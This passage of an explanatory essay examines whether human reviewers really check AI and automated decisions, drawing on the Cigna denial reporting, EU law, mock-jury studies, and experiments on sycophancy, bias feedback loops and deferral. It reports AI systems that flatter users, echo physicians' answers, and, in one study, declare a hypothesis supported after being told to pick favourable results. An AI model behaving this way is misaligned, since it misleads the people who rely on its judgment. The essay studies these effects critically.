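In many American states, a doctor has to review an insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

The system, known as PXDX, checked claims against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted each test or procedure. It sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for denial. PXDX was much simpler than a modern AI model, but it put the doctors in the same position as anyone who signs a machine's drafts. According to former employees, the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took 10 seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims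 in two months, which would have taken about ten years of full-time work at ten minutes per claim.

One of the rejected patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to cover the test as "not medically necessary" in a letter signed by a medical director. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

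Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after patients had received their care. The internal documents do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Most may have been correct, in which case a careful doctor would have rejected those claims too, but taken longer.

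If the former employees are right, this was rubber-stamping on a huge scale. One difference from circular deference is that Cigna chose its list deliberately, while nobody set the lean of the foundation director's assistant as policy. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that PXDX claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". So people inside the company knew how claims were being decided, but patients, who received a letter with a doctor's name on it, had no way to know.

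### Why the hotline staff did better

Formal authority doesn't explain the difference. Cigna's medical directors had the legal power to decide a claim. Hotline staff had to ask a supervisor before turning away a case with the mandatory label, but they turned away about a third of those cases.

The hotline staff had other information and time to look at it. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct details while the tool was reading zeros. The Cigna doctors reportedly saw no patient records at all. Having ten minutes instead of one second would not have helped them unless they had also opened the file.

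Incentives differed too. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had handled. A conventional review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth, so careful review would have defeated the purpose of the system. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistakes would come back to the doctor who had signed the denial. At the hotline, the agency could investigate only a limited number of families, so staff who accepted every label would have used up visits that other children needed.

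De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to the staff's experience. Staff had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool also gave a score without reasons, which may have sent staff back to the original records, though the researchers note that an explanation might instead have helped them spot the fault. Unlike PXDX, which gave doctors a finished decision, the tool only estimated risk, and staff also had to consider things like recent investigations of the same family.

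With only two cases that differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell which difference mattered most. Allegheny County also disclosed its own fault and worked with the researchers, while journalists learned about Cigna from internal records and former employees. Agencies willing to open their review process to outsiders probably have better review than most, so the hotline is unlikely to be typical.

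### When does a human review count in law?

Article 22 of the GDPR limits solely automated decisions, and data protection authorities read it more strictly than its wording alone suggests. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats European guidance that an organization cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's output "without any actual influence on the result", the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

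A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds would fail this test, though the GDPR doesn't govern an American insurer's claims. Signing denials this way may also violate American state rules. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were truly rubber-stamping the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

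In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

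The Court was worried about a gap in protection. The lender made the decision but couldn't explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but said that it had decided nothing. This is very close to circular deference, since each party could say the other was responsible. Under the ruling, who made the decision depends on how heavily the person relies on the score, rather than on who signs. But the ruling doesn't say how much reliance is enough, and reliance varies widely, from a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score to a hotline that turns away a third of the cases labeled mandatory.

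Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who these people are or how to enforce the requirement.

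None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products.

These rules would catch a director who signs letters unread, but probably not one who reads every letter and finds each persuasive, because the rules mostly concern what the reviewer knows and is allowed to do. The Greenfields analysts were competent, had all the data and could overrule the agent, but still followed a coin flip on most of their choices. The guidance's phrase about "actual influence on the result" comes closest to the swap test. One could argue that a director who would have signed either letter had no influence on the result,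 but a regulator couldn't establish that from her file.

### The price of overriding an AI

A reviewer who has the time, information and authority to disagree may still have good reasons not to. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 23, 2026) describes experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In the main experiment, from 2025, more than 1,300 people considered the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors learned about AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). For the brain bleed, the results were roughly as follows.

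| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

The jurors' reaction was understandable, since a radiologist who dismisses a warning has arguably been more careless than one who never received any. But juries only see the overrides that ended badly. They can't weigh a radiologist's one wrong override against the hundred false alarms she rightly dismissed, because those never reach court. Telling jurors the AI's error rate supplies some of this context, and it made them more lenient. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's all-clear was wrong.

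The radiologist's safest course is therefore to accept any flag and order another scan. She loses little if the flag was false, since the patient goes through the scan and the worry, and somebody else usually pays. Michael Bernstein of Brown, who led the study, warns that this will encourage defensive medicine. In hospital data, such scans would look like automation bias, although the radiologist may have judged the image correctly and been afraid to rely on her judgment.

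The foundation director faces a weaker version of the same pressure, even without a lawsuit. If she funds the chemist against the assistant's advice and the project fails, the file will contain a letter that advised against it, whereas following the advice would at least have given her support for her choice.

The penalty for disagreeing with an AI depends on how the doctor worked. In a second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. AJMC (2026) reports that 74.7% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, and 52.9% did so if she had read it once before seeing the AI's result and once after. A hospital might see this as a legal reason to have radiologists form their own view before they consult the AI, although the jurors may have been rewarding the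 extra effort of a second reading rather than the independence of the first. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that reading twice also has drawbacks.

Jurors also care what the AI recommended. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The physician had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and an AI had recommended either that dose or the other. People rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages for 1,202 American adults:

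| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the physician gave, having the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points. But a physician can't choose what the AI recommends, only whether to follow it. If it recommends the standard dose, rejecting the advice lowers the physician's rating by 0.71 points (from 5.45 to 4.74). If it recommends the nonstandard dose, rejecting the advice lowers the rating by only 0.13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. German doctors, who stood in for the court-appointed experts that carry the most weight in German malpractice cases, showed the same broad pattern. The legal pressure to agree with the AI is strongest when it recommends the standard treatment, and may be slight when it recommends a nonstandard one.

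All of these are reactions to short written scenarios. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the size of the effect could be quite different in an actual trial. Bettelheim also reports that courts have set few precedents on AI in fields like radiology. But doctors may respond to what they expect juries to do, so the belief that overriding an AI is legally dangerous could change their behavior before any court has ruled on it.

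Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Such laws would help doctors who follow bad AI advice, but would do little for a radiologist who overrules a correct flag, because in her case the AI made no mistake. They could therefore make agreeing with the AI even safer for doctors without reducing the risk of disagreeing.

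## How the reviewer's answer returns to the AI

When the foundation director approves the chemist's grant, an answer that came from an AI can return to an AI as a human opinion and influence later drafts. Her AI assistant may save the approval as a fact about her preferences, and a developer may train the next model on the signed letter. If other foundations use the same assistant, their matching decisions may look like a consensus.

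### An AI that agrees with its own suggestion

Suppose the director asks about another unusual chemist a month later, and mentions that the foundation likes to back risky early work. She believes this, but she got the idea from the assistant's first letter. The assistant now has a clear statement of its user's view, so it recommends approval again. The director sees that the assistant agrees with her and becomes more confident in a policy that nobody at the foundation chose.

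This depends on how readily the assistant agrees with the reviewer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025; presented at CHI 2026) cites experiments in which models agreed more with a belief when the user stated it in the first person. If that holds in human review, an AI is more likely to endorse its own suggestion after a person has adopted it.

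Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave these chat histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

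| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

A memory profile is a short summary of the user, drawn from past conversations. The researchers paired it with an instruction to personalize the answer, and that instruction may explain much of the profile's effect. Unrelated, machine-generated conversations also made three of the models 5 to 15 points more sycophantic, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the user.

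Approval from a sycophantic model is weak evidence, and the user can't tell from the answer how weak it is. Suppose a user is as likely to be right as wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro always approves when the user is right. Without a history, it also approves 30% of the time when the user is wrong, so when it approves, the user has a 1 / 1.30 ≈ 77% chance of being right. With a memory profile, it approves about 75% of the time when the user is wrong, so the chance falls to 1 / 1.75 ≈ 57%.

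Saved memory can also hide where a view came from. In an opinion essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou advise researchers to check whether an assistant has turned "a past opinion into an assumed fact". A note that the director "prefers high-risk grants" would look the same whether she had thought of the policy herself or taken it from a draft.

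Jain and colleagues didn't test views that the AI itself had suggested, or measure whether users became more confident in them. The effect may also be shrinking, since the newest of the five models, GPT 5.1, showed no significant change. Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in an AI and their dependence on it, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. But people can trust an AI more without becoming more confident in a particular opinion.

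### Do people want an adviser who agrees with them?

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, followed by eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. The participants' preferences were more complicated than always favoring advisers who agreed with them. If people always did that, they would be choosing to keep this loop going.

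One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

- Go, because being there shows that you care.
- Go, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Across the dilemmas, participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one that matched only their decision.

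However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's favored decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do. Someone who values friendship may still have wanted to stay home, in which case the "opposing" adviser was agreeing with her. The result shows that people care about an adviser's reasons, but it is weaker evidence that they want to hear disagreement.

The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advice first. Their choices shifted by 12.9 points from the adviser that shared only their values toward the one that matched them on both counts, and no adviser was a clear favorite. The share who wanted no adviser at all was 12% for consulting, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on the participant's behalf.

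People with stronger values were more likely to refuse a draft. The third of participants who most clearly put one value above another chose to write the message without an adviser 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest priorities. This result was exploratory, and the tasks were hypothetical. But if it holds at work, the people who accept drafts will tend to be those with the weakest views of their own, and an AI that learns from their decisions will mostly be learning from its own suggestions.

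### Accepted errors become training data

Developers often have an AI label data and then pay people to correct the labels, which is cheaper than having people label everything. Developers can then train the next model on the corrected labels. If a reviewer accepts a wrong label, the next model learns from it as though a human had chosen it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people check such labels. They showed each of 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

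They randomly varied three conditions:

- whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the right one
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75

Workers who had to enter the right figure when they rejected the AI's rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement. Accepting a figure took one click, while rejecting it meant finding another number in the table. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between workers.

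The requirement therefore barely changed the total number of mistakes, but it changed which kind people made. A missed error leaves the AI's mistake in the data for the next model, whereas a false alarm replaces a correct answer with a mistake the AI never made. Requiring corrections kept the data closer to the AI's original answers, whether or not they were right.

Workers' attitudes toward AI made a meaningful difference, but the bonus and the first three figures did not. Workers who viewed AI more favorably missed more errors and were less accurate. The workers who hadn't taken the attitude survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who viewed AI favorably, so an ordinary group of annotators may be fairly trusting of AI.

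Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Suppose an AI produces 100 misspelled or invented numbers and 100 rule errors. At these rates, 18 of the first type and 69 rule errors would remain after review, so the share of rule errors would rise from 50% to 79%. Human review would remove most of the careless errors, but the next model would still learn a consistent misunderstanding of the rules. Each type of error appeared in only a few tables, so the rates could differ a lot elsewhere.

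Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they couldn't tell how many errors the suggestions caused. They also didn't train a model on the corrected labels, so the effect on the next model is an inference.

### Can a small bias grow?

An earlier experiment trained a model on people's answers and then let it influence other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people, each group for half a second, and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

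The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, producing a model whose answers were "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged faces over 300 trials. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Participants answered "sad" 50% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers, and by the last block their first answers were "sad" 61% of the time.

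These people answered before they saw the network's output for that group of faces, so they were not copying it. They had learned its bias from earlier trials. A reviewer who records her own view before opening a draft could likewise be repeating a bias she picked up from earlier drafts.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. Suppose the faces gave no clue to people's answers, and 53% of the answers were "sad". A network that always output "sad" would match 53% of them, while one that randomly output "sad" 53% of the time would match only 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50.2%. Training for accuracy therefore favors always outputting "sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this using random labels, 53% of which were "sad". The network output "sad" every time. When the labels were accurate apart from the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

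This is a serious concern for judgment calls, because competent people split on them and the facts of a case predict their decisions poorly. If 53% of directors would fund projects like the chemist's, a model trained on their decisions might recommend funding nearly all such projects. This could be one reason the coding agent in the analyst trial kept picking the same options when nobody had assigned it a side, though this explanation is untested.

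The bias didn't grow when people took the network's place. Participants who learned from the first group's answers said "sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. Those who then saw these participants' answers showed no learned bias. The label also mattered, since people who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person were saying "sad" 55% of the time by the end, rather than 61%.

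The bias was 3 points in the first group, 15 in the network, and 11 in the last block of people. If the researchers had trained a second network on that last block, it would have started with nearly four times the original bias. They didn't, and some things might have slowed the growth. For instance, people who worked alone lost most of their bias with practice, and a fresh group might have diluted the rest.

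A loop can also spread good judgment. In another of their experiments, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate in their own first answers. Participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm influenced them, although it affected them as much as the accurate one did.

### Agreement among people who use the same AI

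Suppose the director calls nine other foundations and learns that all of them would fund the chemist. If they all consulted the same assistant, this tells her much less than it seems to. In the coin-flip trial, the agent's lean decided about 72% of the analysts' choices. If ten reviewers hear the same lean, which is equally likely to favor either side, and otherwise choose independently, any two of their choices have a correlation of about 0.72² ≈ 0.52. An average of n such opinions is as precise as an average of

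n / [1 + 0.52(n − 1)]

independent ones. Ten reviewers are worth about 1.8 independent reviewers, and a hundred are worth 1.9.

How far this applies depends on whether different copies of an AI make the same choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund. The agents' estimates varied widely, but all 150 fitted a trend line to the data. None used relative changes, the approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged them to fit a trend line.

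Other choices depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one statistic and all of those running Claude Opus used another. To measure trading volume, 34 of 35 runs of OpenAI's Codex counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude runs. Among the Claude agents, volume typically fell by 4.6% a year when counted in shares but rose by 6.1% when counted in dollars, so an analyst's choice of software could determine whether she reports growth or decline.

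Other evidence suggests that AI does not always make everyone's analysis the same. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents built on four models designed their own analyses. Their results varied about as much as those of human teams, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), and changing the model or assigned persona could shift them.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. They measured how much any two statistical models overlapped in their analytical choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

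| Pair of statistical models | Typical overlap |
|---|---|
| Two from human teams | 0.45 |
| Two from Claude Code | 0.45 |
| Two from Codex | 0.70 |
| One from each agent | 0.55 |
| Human team and Claude Code | 0.38 |
| Human team and Codex | 0.45 |

Claude Code was as varied as the human teams, while Codex was much more uniform. But the two agents, which come from different companies, resembled each other more than either resembled the humans.

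Varied methods also don't guarantee independent conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fit the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates barely changed. Codex's count rose from 3 to 5. Teams that all hope for the same finding could therefore reach it through different analyses, and a reader who compared only their conclusions would see a consensus.

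### AI agents that follow the majority

Agreement among reviewers can influence an AI that sees what they chose. Gao and Xiao had AI agents revise their work twice. After reading reviews written by other AI agents, 42% changed what they measured, but their estimates remained about as far apart as before. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates fell by 80% to 99% among those that moved toward the same kind of measure.

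Gao and Xiao attribute most of this convergence to imitation. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If one measure had been clearly better, the agents should have moved mainly toward it.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied the same tendency with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In their main simulations, each agent saw a list of what 49 others supported and then picked a side. The chance that it picked opinion A closely followed

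P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m runs from −1 if all the others support B to +1 if they all support A. The agent's own lean toward A is h, and β is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority.

For example, an agent with a mild lean toward A (h = 0.2) and fairly strong conformity (β = 2) picks A 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 17% of the time when 80% of the others support B. A group of such agents can stay with B even though each agent leans toward A. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, this was possible on more than 60% of the opinion pairs.

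Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones in the same family. The models also mostly leaned the same way on each question, especially within a family. However, the agents saw only names and opinions, with no arguments or evidence, and no people took part. An agent that could read the reasons for each opinion might conform less.

### Which links researchers have measured

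None of these studies followed the whole circle, from an AI's lean through people's decisions to the lean of the next AI.

| Route | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A user's history makes some models agree more | An AI endorses its own suggestion when the user repeats it, and the user grows more confident |
| Training data | People accept some wrong labels; a network exaggerated people's bias and passed it to others | A second model, trained on those people's answers, has a larger bias |
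| Agreement across teams | AI agents share some defaults and imitate what others chose | Agreement among people who used AI strengthens the next model's defaults |

Glickman and Sharot came closest to testing the full loop, with only the second network missing. Their task had a right answer, so they could see the bias directly. For judgment calls, which have no right answer, researchers could extend the coin-flip trial. They would randomly assign one side to the agents of half the reviewers and the other side to the rest, then train a separate model on each half's decisions. If each new model favored the side its reviewers' agents had argued for, the agents' lean would have passed through the reviewers to the new models. Comparing the lean's strength in the agents and in the new models would show whether it had grown or faded. This would need far more decisions than a small foundation makes,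 but a company that already trains its models on users' choices might have enough.

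## Experiments on withholding or delaying the AI's answer

To keep reviewers from copying an AI's answers and picking up its habits, an organization can withhold those answers completely or until reviewers have recorded their own. Experiments on both approaches have found some benefits. But reviewers may infer something from the absence of an answer, and they may abandon their own answers as soon as they see the AI's.

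### Eighty photos that an AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues ran the most direct early test of withholding, using their system for finding animals in wildlife photos. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photos that the AI had deferred to humans, 20 under each of four conditions. Participants rated how sure they were that a photo contained an animal, which might be a speck on the horizon. The researchers chose the photos so that the AI was right on half of them.

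| What the participant saw with the photo | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both the notice and the prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report for pairs of conditions. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted.

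Seeing the prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on photos the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on photos it got right. Bondi and colleagues attribute the larger loss to people and the AI struggling with the same photos, rather than to people being especially drawn to the AI's mistakes. Without a prediction, people already gave the AI's answer on about 66% of the photos it got right and about half of those it got wrong. The prediction could therefore improve at most 34 answers in 100 where the AI was right, but spoil up to 50 in 100 where it was wrong. If one in six of the people who would have disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, accuracy would rise by 5.6 points where the AI was right and fall by 8.4 where it was wrong, which is close to the observed changes.

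The experiment slightly exaggerates the harm, because the AI was right on half of the photos used in it but on 57.7% of all the photos it deferred. At that higher rate, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

It is less clear why the notice helped. Bondi and colleagues think people took it as a sign that a photo was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each photo. If this explanation is right, the benefit may not last in real use. Participants saw the notice on only half of their photos and didn't know that the AI had deferred all of them. A reviewer who receives only deferred cases would see the notice every time, so she couldn't use it to identify the difficult ones.

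The task was also simple. The participants were mostly amateurs looking for animals, and the AI was an image classifier that gave a verdict without reasons. A current language model would attach an argument, which might inform people or mislead them further. When two wildlife experts took the same survey, the notice helped both of them, but their results otherwise differed somewhat. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their specific results would hold for other data, uses and levels of expertise.

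### When silence looks like an answer

A later experiment found that a deferral notice can mislead clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat cases of acute respiratory failure based on real hospital patients. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, so the AI made three predictions per patient, one for each cause.

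Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the rest, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. These are the results for the predictions that the researchers hid or would have hidden:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
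|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions kept clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as when they saw the AI's mistakes.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the notice to mean the patient didn't have the condition. Clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. That couldn't happen with the wildlife photos, because the AI had only one prediction to show or hide.

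Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the notice appeared, which fits the idea that a notice signals difficulty, but they were no more accurate than without AI. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the researchers didn't design the study to compare these groups.

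This undermines the usual assumption that people decide deferred cases as they would without the AI, and it also matters for judgment calls. Suppose the foundation's assistant writes letters for most proposals but tells the director that it defers to her on the chemist's. If most of its letters recommend approval, she may take the missing letter as a bad sign. The assistant would then have influenced her decision without stating or even having a view on the proposal.

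Withholding some of the AI's advice can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received sound advice on every decision, while the other received it on only some, picked at random. Selective advice made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the advice they got, while those who thought they knew little tended to accept less. The researchers suggest that selective advice spared the confident group the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own. If an organization withholds drafts on judgment calls, its most confident reviewers may therefore question the remaining drafts less.

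Withholding the AI's view may not be best when a system defers to a person. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes a small pilot in which a language model gave people guidance on the cases it deferred. Every participant was more accurate with the guidance than without it, and it helped some of them reach the right answer even when the model was wrong. Written guidance gives a reviewer something to check, whereas the people judging wildlife photos saw only a verdict.

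### Answering before the AI's answer appears

If the AI's view is worth having, a reviewer can record her own answer before seeing the AI's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes people think before they can use the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing designs. The first made people answer before they saw the suggestion and then let them revise, the second made them wait 30 seconds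 for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to copy a wrong answer, but they still did much worse than people without AI on meals the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than simply waiting.

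Overall accuracy barely changed, because forcing also seems to have made people use correct advice less. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its answer appeared immediately and 67% of the time under forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

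Deferred cases may well pass that test. If 40% of the drafts were wrong, as in the insurance example, the net gain would be

0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 5 = 4.6 points

This is a rough estimate from one task about food, but it suggests using cognitive forcing only on the cases an AI defers to a human. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend saving it for the small share of cases where it is likely to help most.

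When the AI's advice was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Experts who kept their first answers

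Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of having experts answer before seeing the AI's output, without combining this with other interventions. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record provisional answers before they could see the AI's output.

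Those eight hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. On findings with the most reliable answer key, answering first helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right:

| | AI's output shown immediately | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
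| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 91% and 90%.

The study suggests that radiologists who answer first may be less likely to seek a second opinion when they disagree with the AI. When radiologists had marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who answered first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. These figures come from few people, some of whom never asked for a second opinion. But committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to reopen the question, which would be unfortunate in the hard cases that a system defers.

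In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians diagnosed difficult cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI and revising their answers. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, but the difference from 82% could be due to chance. They did score 8.9 points higher than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps.

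In the same trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's view. Yet in a sample of these chats, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI apparently had not judged independently, so its agreement was weak evidence that the physician was right.

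To keep their answers independent, the person and the AI must each answer before seeing the other's answer. For example, the foundation's director could save her first view of the chemist in a file that the assistant can't open.

### Physicians and a failing AI

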